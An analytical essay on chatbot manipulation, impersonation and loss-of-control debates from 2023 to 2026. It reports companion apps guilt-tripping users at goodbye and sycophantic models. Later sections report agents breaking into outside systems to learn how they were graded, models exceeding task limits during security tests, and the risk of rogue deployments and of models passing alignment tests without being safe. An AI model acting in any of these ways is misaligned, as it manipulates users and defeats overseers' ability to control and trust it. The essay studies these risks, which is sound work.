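Accuracy tests also miss harms that a chatbot causes without saying anything false. Suppose a lonely man tells a chatbot about a bad evening, and it truthfully replies that it is available at any hour and that he can talk for as long as he likes. If he then comes back every night and stops calling his friends, something has gone wrong that fact-checking would not detect.

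In the spring of 2023 several scholars argued that manipulation was a bigger problem than false information. The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2023) wrote in *Chatbots shouldn't use emojis* that Google's shares had fallen sharply over one factual mistake, and that a company whose manipulative chatbot did serious harm could lose much more. Another philosopher, Michael Klenk, complained in a letter to *The Economist* that an article on the risks of language models had neglected manipulation. TU Delft's *The ethical concerns associated with Large Language Models* reprints the letter, in which he called large-scale manipulation a much deeper problem than the spread of false information.

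The truth framing covers part of the manipulation framing, because a chatbot that passes for a person conveys the falsehood that a person is there. This falsehood resembles the misrepresented "enterprise" in Frankfurt's account of bullshit. But the truth framing doesn't cover cases where people grow attached to programs they know are programs.

### Two definitions and three cases

Impersonation here means that a program presents itself in a way that makes people think it is human. It may say that it is human, or it may have a first name, a photograph and a chatty manner from which people infer it.

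Manipulation is harder to define than impersonation. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, compared how the word is used in medicine, politics and law, and found that in all three, one party influences another's decision through deception or trickery. By that definition, a chatbot that is open about being a machine and accurate about everything else could hardly manipulate anyone. Yet Krook worries most about therapeutic chatbots that make someone's condition worse over months, even if the person knows they are talking to a machine.

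Klenk proposed a broader definition in a 2022 article on online manipulation. In his view, manipulators want their influence to work and do not care whether it works by giving the other person good reasons. They are careless about reasons much as Frankfurt's bullshitter is careless about truth. This definition requires neither a false statement nor a wish to do harm. It also avoids the question of whether a chatbot has intentions, because the carelessness can be the company's, if it rewards whatever keeps people typing and never asks why they stay. *From Large Language Models to Long Lasting Manipulations* (Mooij and Puri, 2025) discusses a chatbot that offers shopping links to a user in distress. The products may be real and the prices correct, but the offer works because the user is distressed.

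Klenk's definition is so broad that it covers much ordinary advertising. A legislator who adopted it would still have to decide which manipulation is serious enough to forbid.

A clearly labelled companion chatbot impersonates nobody, provided that users understand the label. Krook cites an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which some people still took a chatbot for a human despite an explicit notice. Whether the chatbot manipulates users depends on how the company designed it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 occasions on which users said goodbye to popular companion apps. In more than a third, the app replied with a tactic such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In controlled experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to fourteen times, driven by curiosity and anger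 rather than enjoyment. These tactics meet Klenk's definition of manipulation even if the chatbot is labelled.

Conversely, an unlabelled customer-service bot can impersonate a person without manipulating anyone. For example, a customer may believe that "Emma" is an employee when the bot correctly tells her that her parcel will arrive on Thursday. She has the information she wanted and has lost nothing. Anyone who thinks the practice is seriously wrong has to point to its effect on many people over time.

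A chatbot that agrees with everything can also be accurate and labelled as AI. It might give someone who wants to resign from a job a list of real advantages without mentioning the rent. Klenk's definition of manipulation applies if training rewarded the chatbot for pleasing people, whether or not their plans were good. The difficulty is that many users like being agreed with. When OpenAI withdrew its agreeable model GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so loudly that the company promised to change the newer GPT-5. Futurism's *Matter of Life and Death* described the change as making GPT-5 more sycophantic. The same article quotes the journalist Laura Reiley, who believed that her daughter Sophie had kept her darkest thoughts from her human therapist because telling a chatbot had fewer consequences. If Reiley is right, the chatbot did harm more by taking the place of someone who could have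 intervened than by anything it said.

### The ELIZA effect

People formed attachments to chatbots long before language models existed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created the first chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966 (The Guardian, 2023). ELIZA played a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for patterns and applied a rule to turn the sentence around. When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA returned the same words with "my" and "me" changed to "your" and "you". Weizenbaum later wrote, in a passage Krook quotes, that he was "startled to see how quickly and how very deeply" people became emotionally involved.

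The "ELIZA effect" is now the usual name for this reaction, but writers use it for two things. One is a false belief that the program understands or feels. The standard example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The other is an emotional response without any false belief. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months when she tried it and, after a few exchanges, asked him to leave the room. She may have wanted privacy. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* points out that nothing in the record suggests she thought ELIZA was real, although people often tell this as a story about gullibility.

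Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) explain how the second kind is possible in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compared reading a novel to a child's game of make-believe. A child who uses a cup as a stethoscope does not believe it is one, and a person watching a horror film can be frightened of snakes without believing any are in the room. Voinea and colleagues argue that a user can similarly treat a chatbot's text as the speech of a friend or lover within a game. Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo, did not believe he was real but said that "the effects that he has on my life are real".

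The title of their paper alludes to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), which people blamed for a series of suicides. In 2023, comments on Gary Marcus's newsletter article about the Belgian death included the same comparison as an objection: what had a chatbot done that Goethe had not? Others replied that no novel becomes a personal adviser. Voinea and colleagues add that Goethe could not see who was reading or change the book once readers had it, whereas a company can monitor conversations and alter the chatbot after release. They therefore hold companies morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harm, even though the companies cannot control every sentence a chatbot produces.

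The two meanings call for different remedies. A notice that the user is talking to a machine corrects a false belief, but someone like Ayrin already knows this. Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, focus instead on the design choices that encourage attachment.

### The Belgian open letter

Five scholars, all Belgian or based in Belgium, had made the point about labels in an open letter in March 2023, three days after *La Libre* reported the Belgian death. *We are not ready for manipulative AI* appeared on the website of KU Leuven, a university in Flanders. The five were Nathalie Smuha, Pierre Dewitte and Yves Poullet, who work on law, Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology in Vienna, and Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches the ethics of AI at a business school. Dozens of other academics also signed the letter.

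They argued that most users know a chatbot is not a person but respond emotionally anyway, so a duty to identify chatbots as machines would not protect people enough. They asked for public information campaigns, better education, and a requirement that developers identify and test for risks before release. They also thought the European Union's draft AI Act needed stronger safeguards.

De Ketelaere was more specific in an interview with the journalist Pierre-François Lovens (2023), *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*. She wanted campaigns aimed at doctors, psychiatrists and psychologists, and she wanted the EU to reclassify chatbots as "high risk" or "unacceptable". She compared chatbots with new medicines, which manufacturers must test for side effects before selling them.

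De Ketelaere's explanation of the man's conversations was less convincing. Because some replies contained exclamation marks and phrases such as "Oh, God no", she first concluded that a person was "having fun" with him through the chatbot. She then found that the platform's developers could not type replies live, but still believed that they had made the chatbot more human by importing fragments of real conversations. That is possible, but a language model can produce exclamations without such help, as Sydney's declarations of love had shown six weeks before. The difference matters for policy because she was more worried about obscure developers than about ChatGPT, whereas the protests over GPT-4o two years later involved ordinary users of the best-known chatbot.

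The case was a weak basis for the letter. Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the Belgian broadcaster VRT, wrote that VRT had given up an interview with the widow because it could not get answers about matters such as the man's earlier mental health. But the argument about labels depends on how people in general respond to chatbots, so it would hold even if Eliza had played no part in the death.

### Dennett's counterfeit people

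Daniel Dennett gave impersonation much more weight. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (Dennett, 2023), he called programs that pass for human "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". Some AI specialists had a similar worry. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. His *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* described the systems concerned as able to trick people into believing they are talking to a peer.

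Dennett compared counterfeit people to counterfeit money. A forged banknote cheats the person who accepts it, but societies have punished forgery severely, sometimes with death, because it undermines trust in money generally. Counterfeit people, he argued, would undermine trust between people in the same way. Even if everyone learned to detect them, the harm would be enormous, because people would have to be suspicious of every stranger online.

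Dennett thought that people would be easy to deceive because they habitually adopt what he called the intentional stance, predicting and explaining something's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Anything that talks sensibly prompts this response, and he considered the impulse almost impossible to resist, even for experts.

Dennett argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that whoever runs counterfeit people can use them to distract citizens and exploit their fears. Citizens would then accept policies that made them even easier to manipulate, or would stop paying attention. He added that these programs, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce, and so might evolve beyond anyone's control.

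His remedies follow the laws against forgery. He wanted to outlaw making counterfeit people and passing them on, with "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled a watermark. Companies would be strictly liable for misuse of their products, so a victim would not have to prove negligence or bad intent. The watermark would work like the EURion constellation, a pattern on banknotes that many copying machines recognise. Phones and computers would detect the watermark in a fake message and interrupt the message with a warning.

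The comparison with EURion is flawed. Central banks print that pattern on genuine notes, and a forger who copies the note copies the pattern too. Dennett's watermark would have to be on the fakes, so it depends on the makers of counterfeit people marking their own work. Large companies might comply for fear of the penalties, but a swindler running a freely available model on his own computer would have a strong reason not to.

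Some philosophers found the essay hard to reconcile with Dennett's earlier work. A commenter on *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, argued that anyone who thinks it is useful to treat a chatbot as a person could use Dennett's own theory against him. Other commenters replied, persuasively, that Dennett had never held that every system worth describing in terms of beliefs and desires is a person. He could accept that a chatbot has beliefs of a limited kind and still want to forbid it from posing as a person.

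### Schliesser's reply and a second objection

In *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), the political philosopher Eric Schliesser, who had commented on a draft of Dennett's essay, shared Dennett's concern but doubted his account of the history of counterfeiting. Schliesser thought forgery had mainly harmed the sovereign, who needed control of the currency to collect taxes and pay salaries. In many periods, false money even helped trade when gold and silver coins were scarce. States abolished the death penalty for forgery in the nineteenth century, once power had passed to parliaments and peoples, and Schliesser took this as a sign that a pluralist society can survive a lot of counterfeiting.

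Tim Worstall, one of Schliesser's readers, pointed out that making coins from cheap metal and making good coins without the king's permission were separate crimes. The first destroyed confidence in money, while the second only deprived the king of his fee. Schliesser conceded the point, which supports Dennett's argument because a program that passes for a person is like a coin made from cheap metal.

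Schliesser also rejected the premise about democracy, arguing that large democracies have never had a fully informed electorate. They manage because parties, newspapers, interest groups and officials make up for what individual voters do not know. Some important acts, such as marrying or voting in a legislature, still largely require people to appear in person.

Schliesser mainly warned that if a government wanted to be certain that nobody online was fake, everyone would have to prove who they were, which could lead to a surveillance society that nobody had intended. He wanted legislators to hear experts and act soon, but to weigh the danger of surveillance against the danger of deception. His warning applies most strongly to Dennett's harshest measures. A rule that companies must label their chatbots does not require users to prove who they are.

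A second objection is that many of the harms Dennett described do not require a convincing artificial person. Another of Schliesser's readers observed that human swindlers already exploit lonely people on dating apps, and that broadcasters already mislead voters. Software can also do harm without imitating a person. Krook describes a British inquest in which the coroner found that automated recommendations on Instagram and Pinterest had contributed to a teenager's death.

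This objection affects Dennett's two claims differently. His claim about trust depends on counterfeit people, because recommendation systems do not make anyone doubt strangers. But powerful interests could capture attention, as he predicts, without counterfeit people, and a ban on counterfeits would leave most of that power untouched. Dennett could reply that conversation is more effective than a stream of videos and that programs make it cheap. Ienca (2023), in *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation*, takes a similar middle position, arguing that manipulation by machines does not differ in kind from manipulation by people but that some of its features may help it get past a person's defences.

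### Harari on language

Yuval Noah Harari thought the danger went beyond individual conversations. He first made the case in *The New York Times* on 24 March 2023, with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who had founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of social media. They called language the operating system of human culture. They argued that laws, money, religions and nations exist because people tell one another about them, so a machine that masters language can alter all of these from within. Social media, they wrote, had been humanity's first contact with AI, and humanity had lost. Programs that only chose which posts people saw had polarised societies, and the new ones could also write the posts. They wanted to slow deployment to give institutions time to adapt.

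*GPTs and other gollems* (2023), a critique of a talk Harris and Raskin gave that month, notes that they applied the framework of their 2020 documentary about social media to language models. The comparison is informative about companies that compete for attention, but less so about what happens in a conversation, where people can ask questions and argue back.

Harari's essay in *The Economist* on 28 April went into more detail. He imagined people debating abortion or the war in Ukraine online with programs they mistook for fellow citizens. They would waste their time trying to change a program's opinion, while the program could refine its messages until one of them worked. He also expected programs to use intimacy to influence people. A chatbot doesn't need feelings to make people attached to it, and Harari noted that Lemoine had risked and lost his job over one. He argued that democracy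 is a conversation and cannot survive if citizens do not know whether they are talking to humans. He proposed safety checks before release, and he wanted the first rule to require AI to disclose that it is AI.

Harari was arguing within his expertise when he said that institutions depend on shared stories. But money also depends on courts and tax offices, which do not disappear when someone tells a better story, and Schliesser's point about overlapping institutions applies here too. Harari's other claims, that programs can refine messages for each listener and win people over through intimacy, are predictions about technology and psychology that experiments can test. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, Harari later reused his metaphor, warning that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could destroy the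 same "operating system".

### How far chatbots persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with almost 77,000 people and found that conversations with language models could shift people's political views. Harari and his co-authors were right that command of language alone would give machines considerable influence.

They were less right about how it would work. In the same experiments, tailoring messages to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive. Chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. So, at least in politics, the truth and manipulation framings overlap more than their advocates supposed.

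Chatbots can persuade people who know they are talking to a machine, which is awkward for both Harari and Dennett. Requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines may preserve trust between strangers, which was Dennett's main concern, but it will not prevent the chatbots' arguments from persuading people.

### How far they create dependence

The evidence on dependence is less exact. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, reports tests of three products. Replika had strong safeguards but fostered dependency. Character AI allowed deception and sexualised content without protections. Snapchat's My AI restricted some features for young people but still raised concerns. The Replika result supports the Belgian scholars' view, since it suggests that a product can have strong safeguards against dangerous content and still encourage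 people to rely on it.

Using chatbots for company and advice seems fairly common among young people, according to a survey described by Better Internet for Kids, a European online-safety network. 17% of young people saw AI as a kind of friend, and 20% used it to feel less alone. Around half used chatbots at least occasionally for personal advice, and about a quarter discussed things with them that they would not share with anyone else. Only 5% thought that AI could replace time with other people, so the survey offers little evidence that young people in general are withdrawing from human company.

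Psychiatrists have nevertheless adopted the explanation given in 2023. In an open letter published in December 2025, about 1,200 signatories asked lawmakers and companies to protect children from companion chatbots (Psychiatric Times, 2025). According to the letter, social media had "hacked attention" and AI was now "hacking attachment", which is close to what Harari, Harris and Raskin had written.

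It is unclear whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. Fang and colleagues, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people for four weeks and randomly assigned them to different kinds of conversation, by text or by voice. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how long to talk, and those who were struggling may have talked the longest.

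## Loss of control and its different meanings

The company that runs a chatbot can still change or withdraw it, however much people depend on it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in August 2025. Some people who warned about loss of control in 2023 feared that developers would lose this ability. Others used similar words for quite different fears, and people with one of these fears often dismissed another.

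### Three fears

In its plainest sense, loss of control means that the operators of an AI system cannot correct or stop it. They find it doing something they did not intend, and they try and fail to retrain it or switch it off, perhaps because it has copied itself to other machines. In a milder form, they can switch it off but cannot reliably predict or limit what it does while it is on. Gary Marcus worried about the milder form. In an interview that Taipei Times (2023) published on 5 June, he said he was not very concerned about extinction, "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. He was troubled that "we're building AI systems that we don't have very good control over".

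Loss of control can also mean that a society hands its decisions to machines. Each machine may do what its operators ask, and somebody could switch it off, but so much work depends on it that nobody is prepared to. The philosopher Gus Skorburg (2026) fears something similar in *Will AI Harm Us?*. He doubts that AI will seize power, arguing that today's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are too unreliable. Making them reliable, he says, will usually mean rebuilding human work around them, and this worries him more than an AI takeover. Julian Togelius, a professor quoted in NYU's *AGI's ETA*, also thinks a society that outsources its thinking is a greater risk than machines taking over.

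Finally, the phrase can mean that a few companies control a powerful technology and answer to nobody. The public has then lost control, even if the machines obey their owners perfectly. Emily Bender and three co-authors took this position in March 2023. They called "powerful digital minds" imaginary and accused the companies claiming to build them of centralising power.

A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that a ban on publishing models openly would make sense if the goal were to prevent an AI beyond human control. But such a ban could also interfere with rules against monopolies.

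### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) can accommodate all three fears. Its opening paragraph describes AI companies "locked in an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". Competition between companies drives the loss of control over the race, while the minds are out of control because engineers do not understand them.

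The next paragraph contains four questions: whether to let machines fill people's sources of information with "propaganda and untruth", whether to automate every job (including the fulfilling ones), whether to create nonhuman minds that could one day replace humans, and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". The truth framing and the loss-of-control framing therefore reached the public within a few lines of each other.

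The letter contains no argument connecting its questions. A reader could easily supply one, for instance that people who cannot tell what is true cannot supervise powerful machines. But the questions also work as a list of separate worries, and a person could sign because of any one of them. The last question does not specify who would take control. It seems to mean machines, since it follows the question about nonhuman minds. But according to the next sentence, "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, which points to companies.

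The main demand was narrower than the questions. The Future of Life Institute wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that this did not mean a ban on systems already on the market. The pause would therefore not have stopped ChatGPT and Bing from inventing newspaper articles.

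The Institute's longer-term reforms did address falsehood. It wanted laboratories to make existing systems more accurate, and it wanted watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic material. It also called for liability for harm caused by AI and new regulators to track the most capable systems and the computers that run them. These proposals were far less controversial than the pause.

The threshold for the pause was also unclear, as Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. It was "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter but "larger than GPT-4" in the Institute's later explanation. A smaller model can be more capable than a larger one, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size.

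### Who signed the two documents

By 5 May 2023 the pause letter had 27,565 signatures. The Institute's selection of prominent signatories begins with two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and includes Yuval Noah Harari, his co-authors Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, and Marcus. Other scholars from outside AI in the selection include the philosopher Huw Price, the political theorist Danielle Allen and the psychologist Joshua Greene.

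The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, is a single 22-word sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Russell signed this too, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Kevin Scott, the Microsoft executive who three months earlier had been unable to explain Sydney's declarations of love. Several philosophers also signed, including Daniel Dennett, Peter Singer, Peter Railton, Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who is known for his work on consciousness.

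| Scholar | Field | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harari | History | Signed | Not among the names displayed |
| Marcus | Psychology (borderline case) | Signed | Not among the names displayed |
| Dennett | Philosophy | Not in the published selection | Signed |
| Chalmers | Philosophy | Not in the published selection | Signed |
| Price | Philosophy | Signed | Signed |
| Greene | Psychology | Signed | Signed |

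A name's absence from either list is weak evidence that the person did not sign, because the Institute's selection covers a tiny fraction of the letter's signatures and the Center's web page in October 2024 did not display every signatory at once. However, Marcus's June remark about extinction suggests he would have had reservations about the statement.

The statement also does not mention control or explain how AI might cause extinction, so someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it without believing that machines would ever disobey anyone. Dennett had suggested in *The Atlantic* two weeks earlier that counterfeit people might evolve beyond human control, and his signature is consistent with that. But his essay was mainly about impersonation, and he evidently saw no conflict between the two concerns. Neither did Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center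 for AI Safety. In the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he named misinformation among the immediate risks people already faced and asked governments to confront the threat to human existence as well.

### Danger without superintelligence

Many colleagues knew Marcus as a sceptic about language models and were surprised when he publicised the fears of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind them. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written the day before the pause letter's official release, Marcus replied that his beliefs had not changed. He still thought language models had little to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as versatile as a person, and he did not expect machines to improve themselves rapidly any time soon. He was worried about what he called "MAI risk", the risk from *mediocre* AI that is unreliable but widely used.

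The argument depends on a distinction between intelligence and power. A person of modest intelligence who obtained the nuclear codes could destroy the world, so the danger depends mostly on how much a person or program has access to. Marcus thought that access was growing quickly. Millions of people were using chatbots, and one start-up, Adept, had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software. Criminals had also taken an interest, and he cited a report by Europol, the EU's police agency, on how language models could help with fraud, impersonation and terrorist propaganda. In the worst case, he wrote, AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a nuclear war or a pandemic, though he did not claim to know how likely that was.

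He concluded that "the real issue is control" and called current models a dress rehearsal for later systems that might be harder to control. He refused to choose between present and future risks. In a note, he pointed out that cancer kills more people than sepsis, but that this is no reason to stop working on sepsis.

Marcus used "control" to mean two different things. When a chatbot insults a user against its developer's wishes, the developer lacks control of the program. When a swindler uses a chatbot to write convincing letters, the program does exactly what its user asks, but the developer lacks control of the customer. A more obedient program would help with the insults but not with the swindler. His point about access has held up well, since the most serious incidents of 2026 involved AI agents that had reached the internet. His word "mediocre" has not, because those agents were among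 the most capable in the world.

### The reply from the critics of large models

The Institute had cited several works to support its claim that AI poses profound risks, including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of ever larger language models. The paper's authors objected. Bender was glad that the signatories had asked about propaganda and untruth, but Reuters reported that she called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) set out their full case on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist and Mitchell was another of the four authors, so this was largely a dispute among people who knew the technology.

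Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell supported the open letter's call for watermarks, which "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had proposed in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology executives should not decide such matters, but nor, they added, should academics who depended on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted a say for those most affected, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output. Their main objection was to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds". They thought it encouraged people to trust ChatGPT uncritically by making them believe a sentient being had produced the text. If that is right, the letter aggravated the problem raised in its first question, which asked whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda and untruth.

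They argued that the same language shifts responsibility from companies to machines, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products generate. In their view, companies had chosen the race between laboratories for profit and regulation could change their choices, so society did not have to adapt to the race as if it were a natural process.

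Gebru and colleagues overstated one point when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They listed the spread of synthetic media as one of those harms, but the Institute had asked about it in the letter and proposed a remedy they supported. They were right that the letter contains nothing about exploited workers or the use of other people's data.

Their argument about accountability is persuasive, but it does not show that operators will be able to stop their machines. The owner of a chemical plant is responsible for a leak whether or not the engineers can close the valve. Dismissing the fear about operators would require showing that they will be able to stop their machines, and the statement contains no technical argument for that.

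### The technical case for concern

The best-known technical argument comes from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which the Future of Life Institute cited in the pause letter, and it does not require a machine to have a mind. Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective and leave it to find the best means. If the objective omits something people care about, a more capable machine does more damage, because it is better at pursuing that flawed objective. The machine also has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if nobody has given it a survival instinct, because a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once it is switched off.

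Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose that a machine has a plan worth *u* to the people it serves, and that it has only a range of estimates for *u*. If it goes ahead, the expected value is the average of those estimates, E[*u*]. If it switches itself off, the value is zero. It can also wait for a person who will allow the plan when *u* is positive and switch the machine off otherwise. The expected value of waiting is

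E[max(*u*, 0)]

and this is never lower than the value of going ahead or of switching off. If the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6, going ahead is worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 5. A machine that maximised this value would therefore leave the off switch alone. But the advantage of waiting disappears if the machine is certain that its plan is good, and waiting can become the worse choice if the person often decides badly.

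Engineers do not write an objective into a language model as they might into the coffee robot. They adjust it until its outputs score well in training, and it is an open question what, if anything, the resulting program pursues. The argument therefore needs further premises before it applies to such systems. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supply them in an especially strong form:

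1. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability.
2. AI far more capable than people is very likely to behave as if it has goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. Building such a system with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

They conclude that human extinction is the expected result if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. For the first premise they cite the board game Go, in which programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make this premise easier to accept. The conclusion depends mostly on the third premise, and one can take Russell's argument seriously while thinking that premise much less certain than they do. Even Hinton's estimates varied widely. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying that he would tell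 governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but also that he really thought the risk was above 50%.

Richards and colleagues, most of them AI researchers in Montreal, dispute the fourth premise. They argue that an AI system depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and that a superintelligence would presumably recognise this and keep humanity alive. Automating everything from mines to power stations would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene. This is a good reason to doubt that extinction could come suddenly, but it is less reassuring about control, because a system can need electricity from people and still evade their supervision. They also fear that talk of extinction will distract regulators from present harms.

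### The evidence at the end of 2026

In 2023 this dispute was mostly about future systems, but by the summer of 2026 there were incidents to examine. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe the most prominent, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluators were grading them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models entered outside systems without permission during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, where a model exceeded the limits of its task in 9 of 43 runs and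 affected real people and organisations.

Human mistakes contributed to some of these incidents. In Anthropic's four cases, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The British testers had deliberately allowed internet access and removed the model's usual safeguards. An agent that exceeds its instructions in a test is also less serious than a system that nobody can stop. But the incidents show that developers could not reliably keep their most capable agents within set limits, which was Marcus's worry in 2023.

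METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has investigated the stronger fear more directly. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR considered whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find and stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

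In August, Anthropic published its own assessment, *Risk Report* (2026), which addresses misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. The company argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. It conceded that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would make good behaviour in tests less informative. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

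METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic's risk rating but had little confidence in the reasons for it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capability will not keep the risk low if the models keep becoming more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly brief and based only on the company's internal version of the report.

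Growth may also be speeding up, because AI now does some of the research that produces better AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration.

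Judgements about loss-of-control risk are still partly guesswork. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to pass them.

Outsiders also see only what the companies let them see. Any of the four companies METR assessed could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR admitted that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its findings. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most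 of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That may be a good reason, since publishing the evidence could speed up the race that the signatories of the pause letter wanted to slow. But the redactions also leave the public unable to check how well a company controls its AI systems.

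## How news coverage divided its attention

Most people learned about these dangers from the news. Between 2022 and 2024, articles about AI's effects on jobs, politics, privacy and fair treatment far outnumbered articles about human extinction. Misinformation fell in between, but estimates of its share vary widely because researchers classified the articles differently.

The estimates come from content analyses, in which researchers sort articles into categories by written rules and count them.

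### The months around ChatGPT's release

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage in the six months after. The study collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023 on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and *The Times of India*. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it.

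The researchers used software to label every sentence about AI with "semantic frames", which are standard types of situation and much narrower than the framings discussed here. For example, the word "warning" signals a situation in which a speaker warns about a topic. They then picked out the frames connected with danger. At least one of these appeared in 37.7% of articles before the release and 44.8% afterwards, and the share of frames about warnings tripled.

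A sentence about danger may present AI as the remedy, so two annotators also read 400 of these sentences. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the growth came from specific abuses such as fraud. Broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sentences.

Artificial general intelligence appeared in about 1.9% of articles about AI both before and after the release. The number of articles mentioning it rose from 15 to 100, so readers of general news had many more chances to come across the idea. The share is only a rough guide to coverage of existential risk, because a journalist can write about extinction without using the term "artificial general intelligence". The researchers did not count misinformation separately.

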